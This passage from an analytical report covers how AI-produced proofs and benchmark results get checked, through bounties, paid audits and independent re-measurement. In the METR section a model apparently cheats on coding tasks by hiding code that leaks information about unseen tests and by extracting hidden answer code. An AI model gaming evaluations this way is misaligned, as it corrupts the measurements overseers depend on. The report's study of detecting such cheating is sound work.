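AGMAI's funding recommendation would help pay for the checks. The company that creates the work would supply the money, and non-profits with established procedures would decide who receives it. OpenAI's promised workshops might bring together people with the right skills, but if the company chooses the topics and guests, it will also influence which results get attention.

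### Mathematicians who refuse to help

The Association for Human Mathematics, or AHM (2026), which wants people rather than AI to lead the discipline, responded to the release on 7 October. It wrote that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" and that publishing more than 700 files at once was "a demonstration of power". It objected that OpenAI had used AGMAI's name to give the release legitimacy while ignoring that group's main request, and it urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

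The Indian Express's *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* put the association's membership at 752. Membership has since passed 1,000, according to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*, an article on a French technology site. Members pledge not to work for or with AI companies or use chatbots to write papers. Some avoid AI in all their research. A member could still read one of OpenAI's manuscripts and publish an objection, but is unlikely to check one as a favour to the company.

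Some mathematicians see AI companies' reliance on them as their main source of influence. In *Mathematicians need to act*, tasmin argues that these companies need experts for verification and clear write-ups, and that experts can choose whether to provide them. If many refused, OpenAI would have to pay for checks, formalise more of its proofs or publish claims that fewer people believed. But colleagues and students may then rely on wrong proofs that those experts could have caught.

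Sam Raskin of Yale, who has taken the less strict pledge, says he keeps hearing that leading mathematicians receive money from Anthropic or OpenAI without necessarily disclosing it, which he calls "toxic". The claim is hearsay, and the article gives no names or sums. A reader who sees a professor praise a proof needs to know whether the developer has paid the professor, even though paid review is normal in many fields and AGMAI itself wants companies to fund the work. Secret payments would also make it harder for unpaid experts to persuade the public that they are independent.

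### The case for publishing everything

Many mathematicians welcomed the October release. Michael Douglas of Harvard called it the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes result. Alex Kontorovich was astonished by a manuscript related to the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved statement about where the zeta function equals zero. Earlier work had excluded zeros from a region that keeps getting thinner, whereas the manuscript claims to exclude them from an entire strip. Kontorovich wrote that a human who had done this would receive an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

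OpenAI says it wants the results to speed up mathematics and that it welcomes outside review. It has promised to withdraw manuscripts it can't repair and to keep earlier versions public so readers can see every correction. It warned from the start that some unformalised results might contain errors.

OpenAI also had a reason to publish quickly. AGMAI had told AI companies to release significant results as soon as possible, as well as to explain and formalise them. Waiting for a formal proof of every result would have left mathematicians working on problems that OpenAI believed it had already solved. As a compromise, Townsend suggested announcing the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Readers would then have started with a smaller collection that did not include the three withdrawn manuscripts.

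### The Yang–Mills proof and the committee that holds it

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It published the model's proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction, and its disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about the limits of fast algorithms. It withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof related to another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. The problem asks whether Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense.

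A "shepherding committee" of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. At 40 hours per 25 pages, one person would need about 1,800 hours to read it, which is more than a working year.

The committee spares other mathematicians from reading a proof that may be wrong. But OpenAI announced the result before the committee had finished, so outsiders have heard the claim but cannot check the proof. Only the committee's five members can look for errors, when hundreds of mathematicians might have done so. Three days after the announcement, mathematicians meeting at the Royal Society in London complained that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress. OpenAI could have avoided both problems by waiting for the committee's view before announcing the result.

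### First Proof, an examination set by mathematicians

In the October release, OpenAI decided how many proofs experts would have to read. Experts had made that decision themselves earlier in the year, when a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge with ten research-level problems from their own fields. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the organisers solved them. The organisers had an answer to each problem, though a correct proof might take a different route from theirs. OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that it is hard to tell whether an attempt is correct without expert review.

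The organisers also banned human mathematical help, but they could not supervise the entrants, and several entries seemed to result from long exchanges with mathematicians. OpenAI described its entry as a week-long sprint in which its models worked with "expert feedback". Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, asked Scientific American how anyone could then judge which part of the work was the AI's.

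An exam like this limits the amount of checking. If two referees spent a week on each answer, one company's ten attempts would take 800 hours to check, compared with 57,760 for the October release, although each additional entrant adds to the total. Because the organisers choose the questions, readers can also see how often a model fails. But First Proof only tests models on problems that the examiners have already solved, so OpenAI's new theorems would still need their own referees.

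## Bounties for errors: Humanity's Last Exam, the ERROR programme and curl

AGMAI asked AI companies to pay for the work of understanding their mathematical results. An organisation can also fund checking with a bounty, a promise to pay anyone who reports a valid flaw. Software companies have used bounties to find security holes for about thirty years. In 2025 the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of very hard academic questions, offered one for reports of faulty questions.

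### How a bounty works

The organiser decides which kinds of flaw qualify, what proof a reporter must supply, who judges the reports and how much a valid one earns. Reporters risk working for nothing, because they may find no flaw and the organiser usually pays only the first person to report one. The organiser has to read every report, including the false ones.

According to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, the security company has received 7,091 reports through its programme since December 2017 and paid for 1,343 of them, or 19%. More than 19% may have been true, because Sophos rejected duplicates and reports outside the scope as well as false claims. The average payment was about $447. In 2025 about 420 people took part and Sophos paid out $59,400, or about $141 per participant, although the top advertised reward was $80,000.

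In the volunteer's dilemma, a bounty raises r, the private reward for checking, but only for people who expect to find an error before anyone else does.

### Writing and reviewing Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI wanted questions that experts could answer and AI models could not. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Anyone with an accepted question could also be a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees.

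Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. If the answer was a word or number, every model had to get it wrong. For a multiple-choice question, one model could get it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

This filter also favours questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer appears to fail, and the question passes. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and no model happened to give the same wrong answer. All 3,500 would pass and make up 27% of the 13,000 that passed.

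Human reviewers were supposed to catch such errors. Each question got one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees, and a second round selected the best questions. But the organisers estimated that a review would take three to five minutes, and they did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. In that time, a reviewer could judge whether a question was clear and hard enough, but often could not tell whether the answer was right.

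### The bounty's terms and yield

Phan and colleagues say they opened the bounty because of this limit on reviewing. It began in February 2025, the month after the benchmark's release, and closed on 21 March. Scale AI published the terms:

| Element | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | Major errors in a question or its answer, but not typos |
| Proof | Enough detail for the organisers to reproduce and understand the problem |
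| Duplicates | First come, first served |
| Judge | The organisers alone |
| Price | No stated sum, and no guarantee of payment even for a serious error |
| Publicity | No public posting of questions or errors, and no disclosure without written consent |

The organisers had told question writers exactly what they could win, but an error-finder had to work for an unknown sum that the organisers could reduce or refuse. A stated price would have let specialists work out whether the search was worth their time. If a share f of questions is faulty, and a person spends t hours on each and wants to earn w an hour, the prize for each error must be at least

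P = wt / f.

If 18% of questions are faulty and checking each question takes two hours at $50 an hour, P is about $556, slightly more than the organisers offered for most of the prize-winning questions.

It is unclear how many errors the bounty found. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the benchmark's results page, reports that the organisers removed every error that people had correctly flagged. The public set shrank from 2,700 questions to 2,500, but this does not show how many errors the bounty found, because the organisers also removed questions that a model could answer with a quick web search and used a reserve to replace some of the questions they had cut. Scale AI had promised a public list of reported errors, but the results page does not give the number of valid reports or the total paid.

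### FutureHouse's 29% and the organisers' 18%

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published a check of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), FutureHouse researchers examined the 321 questions that had no image, using their own agent, Crow, and independent experts. They compared each official answer and its explanation with published research. FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed papers supported about half of the answers and directly contradicted 29%. The remaining answers, about 20%, depended on how one read the question.

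One question in Humanity's Last Exam asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that scientists have only made five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that papers listing the Earth's noble gases leave it out. It blamed the exam's incentives, since question writers had to produce questions the models got wrong and reviewers did not have to confirm the answers.

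The organisers responded by rechecking biology, chemistry and health questions themselves, and found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers. They used several reviewers for each question and let its author reply to objections. When they counted every question that even one expert disputed, the rate rose to 25%. So the rule for counting a dispute accounts for about seven of the eleven percentage points between 29% and 18%.

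Phan and colleagues have a good argument for the stricter rule. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the evidence, such as a decades-old paper, that showed the official answer was right. Counting every objection also produces more false alarms as the number of reviewers grows. If three experts each wrongly and independently reject 5% of sound questions, 14% of sound questions will draw at least one objection. But the drawback of letting question writers reply is that they have their names on the paper and possibly a prize to defend, and may talk a hesitant reviewer out of an objection.

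The other four points could have several causes. The organisers included health questions and gave no sample size for their recheck. They also defended some answers that rest on a contributor's own laboratory work, or that are only the most plausible of the choices given. FutureHouse looked for support in published papers, so it would tend to fault both kinds of answer. Both sides also had a stake in the result, because FutureHouse was demonstrating its product and the organisers were defending their exam.

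Even the lower figure shows that the bounty missed a lot. If 18% is right for FutureHouse's 321 questions, about 58 still had disputed answers four months after the bounty closed. The organisers estimate 15.4% for the whole public set, but they say the audit behind that estimate took place before the release, so it is weaker evidence of what the bounty missed.

The bounty was open for only a few weeks, and specialists had little reason to check every question, since a biologist who spent a day confirming that five answers were correct would have earned nothing. FutureHouse examined every question in its category because it wanted an error rate, which requires counting the correct answers as well as the wrong ones.

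### Alibaba's repair of the benchmark

In February 2026 a team at Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, published *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of the 2,500-question exam. Outside experts reviewed each question, and several AI models attempted it eight times. The team's own experts then accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed repairable, two groups of experts separately proposed corrections and the team chose the final version. They repaired 1,143 questions and left the other 689 as uncertain.

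Many of the repaired questions had faults only in the written explanation, which does not affect a model's score, so more than 668 questions (27%) were sound. The models' results give a better estimate of how many questions had faults that did affect scores. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 percentage points on the text-only questions where the team had changed the wording or the answer, and by 9.95 points on all text-only questions. If the gain came entirely from the changed questions, they made up 9.95 / 38.0, or 26%, of the text-only questions. The results of four other models also give 26%, and those of two more give 24% and 29%.

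A quarter is well above the organisers' 15.4%, although some of the changes fixed garbled notation rather than wrong answers. The repairs raised the scores of the seven models in the main comparison by 8 to 12 points but did not change their order. The repairs to Terminal-Bench had also left its ranking almost unchanged.

All seven models also did better on the changed questions than on the benchmark as a whole. One would expect this if easy questions had passed the original filter because their answer keys were wrong. It could also mean that the repairs favoured the models' answers, which the team used as evidence, though experts made the final decisions.

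Some of the corrections are debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to say how often the second model accepts the draft if both models are the same. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because a chip can produce slightly different numbers when it runs the same model in two ways. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 100%, which is right in theory. An engineer who had measured the rate on a real chip might still defend the original answer, and a bounty's judge would have to decide who was right.

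In September 2026 the organisers released an updated version of HLE-Rolling, a separate copy of the benchmark that they revise with feedback from outside experts. Scale Labs says researchers will need it once models approach the "noise ceiling" of the original. If 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%. The best score on Scale Labs' leaderboard is 54.8%, with a stated margin of error of 1.94 points that allows for chance but not for wrong answer keys.

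### ERROR: paying for the search

The University of Bern runs a programme called ERROR that pays reviewers to look for mistakes in published research, even if they find none. A reviewer receives up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper along with its data and code, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how serious the errors are. The programme began in 2024 with 250,000 francs and planned to review 100 papers over four years, an average of 2,500 francs per paper. One of its first reviews, of a 2018 psychology paper, found only minor errors.

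That result would have earned nothing under HLE's bounty, but it is useful to anyone who relies on the paper. The fee also pays for checking ordinary results that nobody would otherwise have a reason to check, because the programme chooses the paper and then recruits a reviewer, as a journal editor does. The bonus gives the reviewer a reason to look hard rather than just collect the fee.

ERROR asks authors for their consent and pays them a smaller sum for taking part. Reviewers then get the data and someone to answer their questions. However, researchers who suspect that a check would find serious errors in their work can refuse. An AI developer could likewise refuse if a similar programme asked for its trajectories.

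The same approach would have been affordable for HLE. At two hours per question and $50 an hour, one paid check of all 2,500 questions would have cost $250,000, half of what the organisers offered question writers in prizes. Some questions would have needed a second expert or much more time, but the organisers would have known which ones nobody could confirm.

### Dana-Farber and the whistleblower's share

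US law can also reward someone for a check that nobody commissioned, and the sums can be much larger. Sholto David, a British biologist, looks for duplicated and altered images in scientific papers. In January 2024 he published a critique of work by leading researchers at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, and the institute then began to retract and correct papers. In December 2025 it agreed to pay the US government $15 million to settle claims about federally funded research. David reportedly received 17.5% of this, or about $2.6 million.

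He was entitled to a share under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf anyone who obtained public money through false statements. The whistleblower files the complaint in secret and the Department of Justice investigates. If the government takes over the case, the whistleblower normally gets 15% to 25% of the money recovered. If it declines and the whistleblower wins alone, the share is 25% to 30%.

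Institutions can be checked without volunteering, and a court or the government, rather than the accused institution, decides whether the complaint has merit. But the law covers only false claims for government money, so it would not apply to a false benchmark score in an ordinary launch post. A company that knowingly used such a score to win a federal contract might be liable if the score had mattered to the government's decision to pay. The whistleblower may also wait years and receive nothing.

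A reward of this size could also attract weak accusations. But a whistleblower needs a lawyer and has to file a formal complaint, which deters many people who have only a vague suspicion. Reporting a software flaw requires neither, and AI has made it even easier.

### curl and the flood of AI-written reports

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and a small team maintains the version that runs in billions of devices. From 2019 it paid cash for reports of security flaws, eventually more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed ones. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments after a flood of poor reports that people had written with AI, though the team still accepts reports. By his count, the share of reports that proved genuine had fallen from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025.

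A false report may describe a flaw in convincing technical language and cite functions that do not exist. Stenberg has written that each report typically occupies three or four people for half an hour to three hours. If three people spend an hour each on each report, the team works 20 hours for every genuine flaw when 15% of reports are valid, and 60 hours when 5% are. The sender may have spent a few minutes, so a small chance of a reward is enough to justify sending another.

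Larger organisations have the same problem. Sophos says one report was so vivid that its engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce the flaw before finding that it was entirely invented. Bugcrowd, which hosts Sophos' bounty, has tightened its rules and permanently banned accounts that send reports in bulk.

But the platforms also see more good reports. Michael Skelton of Bugcrowd told Sophos that skilled researchers now find one way around a system's access controls, then use AI to look for the same weakness across the customer's other systems. Flaws that once took years to find can now be found within days. Sophos expects genuine findings to become the greater burden, because somebody has to fix each one. Sophos sells security products, so it benefits from such alarm, but its advice to demand better proof is sound whether or not its forecast is right.

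HLE's bounty closed before the worst of the AI-written reports. A similar offer today would probably attract thousands of AI-written objections to its answer keys. Crow's findings suggest some would be right, but the organisers would need chemists and biologists to identify them.

### The price of a bounty for harness flaws

Suppose a benchmark's owner offers $1,000 for each flaw in its harness and receives 100 reports. A quarter are valid, each describes a different flaw, and an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs two hours to judge each report. The prizes come to $25,000 and the judging to $20,000, of which $15,000 goes on invalid reports. More generally, if P is the prize, w the judge's hourly cost, t the hours per report and v the share that are valid, each real flaw costs

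P + wt / v.

This is $1,800 in the example. It would be about $2,050 at Sophos' rate of 19% and $5,000 at curl's 5%, with most of the $5,000 spent on reading false reports.

A deposit makes reporters share this cost. Suppose each pays $50 and loses it if the report is invalid. Someone who can produce a report without effort will then send it only if the chance of winning exceeds 50 / 1,050, or about 5%. This would stop pure guesses but also deter some honest reporters, such as students or people in poorer countries. Reporters would also have to trust the judge, who would keep their deposit after rejecting a report.

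The owner could instead require each report to include a reproduction script, a short program that demonstrates the flaw when run against the official harness. A computer can run the script in a sealed environment and reject the report if the script fails, before an engineer reads it.

The table compares the three designs under two assumptions. The first is that the deposit deters 50 of the 75 invalid reports and two of the 25 valid ones. The second is that the script removes 60 invalid reports and three valid ones, and halves the time needed to judge the rest.

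| Design | Reports to judge | Valid reports | Hours of judging | Total cost | Cost per valid flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 100 | 25 | 200 | $45,000 | $1,800 |
| $50 deposit | 48 | 23 | 96 | $31,350 | $1,363 |
| Reproduction script | 37 | 22 | 37 | $25,700 | $1,168 |

These effects are guesses, and the last row leaves out the cost of building the sealed environment. A script also helps the reporter, who depends less on the judge's goodwill because running it in the harness shows whether the flaw exists. Automated flaw finders such as BenchJack could supply scripts cheaply, which might bring in far more valid reports than the owner had budgeted for. An owner who pays for each report would need a spending limit.

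Another answer that FutureHouse disputed was about what a snakefly eats, and a script cannot check that. For faults in answer keys, the owner could require a published source or a worked derivation, but an expert would still have to read it.

Bounties can also reward the people who caused the problem. In 2022 Sophos paid $20,000 for a report of a flaw that attackers were already exploiting, and it suspects, without firm proof, that the reporter was connected to the attackers. In a benchmark like HLE, a contributor could win a prize for a faulty question and then have a friend claim the bounty for reporting the error. The benchmark's owner could prevent this by holding back part of the contributor's prize until the bounty closes.

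### Bounties at AI companies

AI developers also run bounties, but mainly for security holes and harmful behaviour. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a safety bounty for problems such as an attacker's text taking control of a user's AI agent. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. The listed scope does not mention errors in OpenAI's published evaluation results. OpenAI may also reward other flaws that create a direct path to user harm and have a specific remedy, but an inflated benchmark score would rarely meet both conditions.

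A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, compares the bounty programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None of these programmes pays for finding errors in published scores. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a way to make its models answer a set of dangerous biological questions, and Google offers up to $20,000 for serious flaws in its most important AI products. According to the post, OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six reports, and its recent average payment was $250, the minimum. The post gives several possible reasons, including that OpenAI's systems may already be robust or that few people know about the offer.

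A user who proved that a launch post overstated a model's ability would therefore have no obvious claim to a reward from any of the three companies. Their existing bounties help them fix products before an attacker causes expensive damage, whereas a bounty for errors in their scores would pay people for findings that embarrass them. Under terms like those for HLE, the company would also decide whether a report was valid and when anyone could publish it. A developer could make such an offer credible by letting an outside body judge the reports and allowing reporters to publish after a fixed time.

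## Re-measurement by funded independent bodies: ARC Prize, Epoch AI and METR

A bounty brings in reports of individual faults, but a customer or regulator usually wants to know what a model's score should have been. That requires rerunning the test, and three non-profits, ARC Prize, Epoch AI and METR, employ staff to do this.

These bodies test models year after year, so they can keep questions secret to prevent developers from training on them, and can test every model under the same conditions. Developers sometimes give them access to a model before its release, so their results can appear on launch day. They can also pay for computing that few volunteers could afford. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a results page for a single model, lists twelve runs that cost about $358,000 in total at list prices.

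### How ARC Prize verifies a score

François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation in 2024. Its ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a system can learn something new. In ARC-AGI-3, the system plays small turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. About 500 members of the public played the games before the benchmark's release. ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline.

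ARC Prize publishes some of the games in ARC-AGI-3 and keeps others hidden for testing. To test a commercial model, it has to send the hidden games to the developer's servers, so the developer must agree not to keep the data. ARC Prize still expects some leakage over time, so it calls these games "semi-private" and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It also verifies an outside team's score only if the entry's results on the public and hidden games are within 15 percentage points of each other.

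Developers who lend ARC Prize an unreleased model cannot hold back the result for long, because the foundation publishes it within 30 days of the model's release. But they can prevent a test by refusing its data terms. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days on some of its most capable models. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on one of them, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic would have retained the hidden games. In September 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted that the model still had no published ARC-AGI-3 result. The rule had the same effect as a refusal, but there is no sign that Anthropic was trying to avoid the test, since the rule applied to its customers in general.

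### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On the same day, ARC Prize published the model's scores on the hidden games with each of two harnesses. The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The harnesses differ in what the model retains from one request to the next. Astra reasons privately before making a move. With the Standard harness, it retains only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When a conversation gets too long, the adapter uses compaction, an OpenAI feature that replaces the earlier part with a summary.

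In July, OpenAI had complained about the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game again before every move because the harness discarded its reasoning. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

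ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings for how much reasoning it does:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the setting made little difference to the score. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% may be due to chance. OpenAI advertised the highest of the six scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches the result at the max setting.

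Both scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are correct. The Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface, so its scores are the right ones for comparing models from different companies. The higher score is probably a better guide for a business that builds on OpenAI's software, because it can turn on the memory features. The two organisations disagree about whether the ability being tested includes managing one's own memory. ARC Prize believes a truly general system should manage with only its own notes. OpenAI trains and sells its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so it considers a test without that reasoning unrealistic.

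The problem came from comparing scores across the two harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Its results table listed Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance", but did not explain that the other models' scores came from the Standard harness. The table also left out Astra's score on the Standard harness, 62.7%. A reader would have believed that Astra led Sol by 92 points and Opus 5 by 70, when its leads on the Standard harness were 55 and about 33.

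TNW admits that it repeated the 99.9% and 7.8% figures in its launch coverage without the caveat. It also reports that Opus 5 cleared every level when run with a harness built by Nvidia, so much of the apparent gap between Astra and Opus 5 may have come from the software around the models.

OpenAI's announcement also quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, who praised Astra for beating the human baseline on 96% of levels. That figure also comes from the Provider Adapter, which the quotation doesn't mention. ARC Prize is more careful on its results page, where it says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, meaning a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person. Anyone who read the page on launch day could correct the comparison. No volunteer could have supplied the 62.7% figure, because only ARC Prize could run the hidden games.

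### FrontierMath and its 147 faulty problems

Expert mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve private. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem before Epoch AI used it. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, it found errors in about one in 20.

The true error rate was about eight times as high. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024. On 11 May 2026 it added a notice to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the problems. On 12 June Epoch released a second version, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. In total, 147 problems, or 42%, were faulty. In Tier 4, the hardest group,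 19 of 50 were faulty.

The scores rose but the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts. The corrections make it risky to compare scores from before and after June. GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 38% of the old Tier 4. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%) in the new one, but part of that increase comes from the corrections.

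Epoch has not published what the repairs cost, but Epoch AI's *Funders* lists funding that may have gone towards them. In March 2025 the grant-maker Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $70,000 for "FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements". That is $200 per problem, enough to pay an expert $100 an hour for two hours, which is less time than a typical problem takes to solve. The page also lists OpenAI as a client in 2026 for a "FrontierMath Data Audit", without an amount. If this audit led to the second version, then OpenAI, whose models Epoch ranks, helped pay to correct the answer key.

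Unpaid readers could examine only the few public problems, and one reader found an error in them. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, that reader's post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the first public example made no sense as stated. The mathematician who had written the problem agreed that a formula was wrong, and Epoch corrected it. Apparently nobody had reported the error before. The same reader might have found more if the other problems had been public.

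Some shortcuts are hard even for a problem's author to foresee. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

### OpenAI's ownership of the problems

OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath, and many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems did not know. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Under their agreement, Epoch could not publicly disclose OpenAI's role without its permission. Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark but got it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model. Even then, Epoch did not at first disclose who owned the problems or could see the answers. Epoch acknowledged that it should have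 been more open with the contributors, and promised that in future it would tell contributors about funding and data access from the start.

Critics worried that a company with the questions and answers could train a model on them. Epoch's defence is a held-out set, a group of problems whose solutions OpenAI does not have. If a model had learned the answers, it should do much better on the other problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison:

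| Problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 solved | 42% of 53 solved |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 solved | 55% of 20 solved |

The differences point in opposite directions, and Epoch found neither statistically significant. This is some evidence against cheating, but the held-out sets are too small to rule out a modest advantage. If a model solves a share p of the problems in two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂, chance alone will keep the difference between the groups within

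1.96 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

about 95% of the time. For Tiers 1–3, with p at one half, this is 15 percentage points. The observed 10 points could be luck, or could come from having the answers.

Epoch may test any company's models on these problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, including a rival laboratory that wants to audit the answer key. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that avoids much of this difficulty. It consists of 68 open Erdős problems selected by Thomas Bloom and stated in Lean. There are no answers to leak, and Lean can check any proof a model submits.

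### METR and the model that cheated too much to measure

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and arrived at three very different estimates of its ability. METR expresses ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

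METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about tests it could not see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR finds cheating by reading the trajectories, and when testing Sol it could also read the model's raw reasoning. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

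The estimate depends on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

A few long tasks can move the result this much because of the way METR calculates it. It fits a curve to the successes and failures, roughly of the form

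p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that k is 1 and a model succeeds on 60% of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon is then 24 hours. If the success rate on those tasks rises to 95%, the horizon becomes 304 hours, although the test contains no tasks anywhere near that long. Discarding the attempts instead left METR with no data at all for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs to more than six working years.

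METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The one under its normal rule is probably too low, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly, as Opus 4.8 apparently did when Cursor blocked access to the answers to SWE-bench Pro. But if nobody had read the trajectories, Sol's result would have been more than 270 hours, about 24 times the figure under METR's normal rule.

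The independent measurement had failed, but METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. It concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, and that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer.

### CAISI's advice on cheating and shared trajectories

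Government evaluators face the same problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published guidance in late 2025 based on cheating it had found in its own tests. It warned that spot checks can miss rare behaviour, and advised evaluators to have AI models read trajectories and people confirm what the models flag.

CAISI first instructed its AI reviewers to flag too much, because it preferred false alarms to missed cases, and refined the instructions as people checked the results. When the reviewing models disagreed, the rules were often unclear. The reviewers became much more reliable once they had each task's intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. CAISI now runs coding tests without internet access, but in cybersecurity tests it lets models install software packages and visit approved sites.

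CAISI also wants evaluators to share trajectories so others can look for cheating and confirm that the test conditions were consistent. It gives SWE-bench's git-history loophole as an example. Evaluators who need to protect a hidden test can publish trajectories for a representative subset of its tasks. If they can't do that either, CAISI suggests describing their settings and how they searched for cheating.

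CAISI also benefited from such sharing. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading trajectories they had posted. Some of its instructions to models were also poorly worded. One set forbade them to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would.

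ARC Prize already publishes replays of games, and Epoch lets readers browse the logs for FrontierMath's public problems. METR's post on Sol describes two kinds of cheating but includes neither the trajectories nor the number of attempts METR reclassified, so outsiders can't tell whether a slightly different definition of cheating would have changed the 11.3-hour result. NIST (2025) expects cheating to become a bigger problem if more capable models also get better at finding ways to do it.

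### Money, access and the number of models tested

All three non-profits have more money than any volunteer, and all depend on AI companies in some way.

| Body | Funding | What a developer can refuse or delay | Limits on capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
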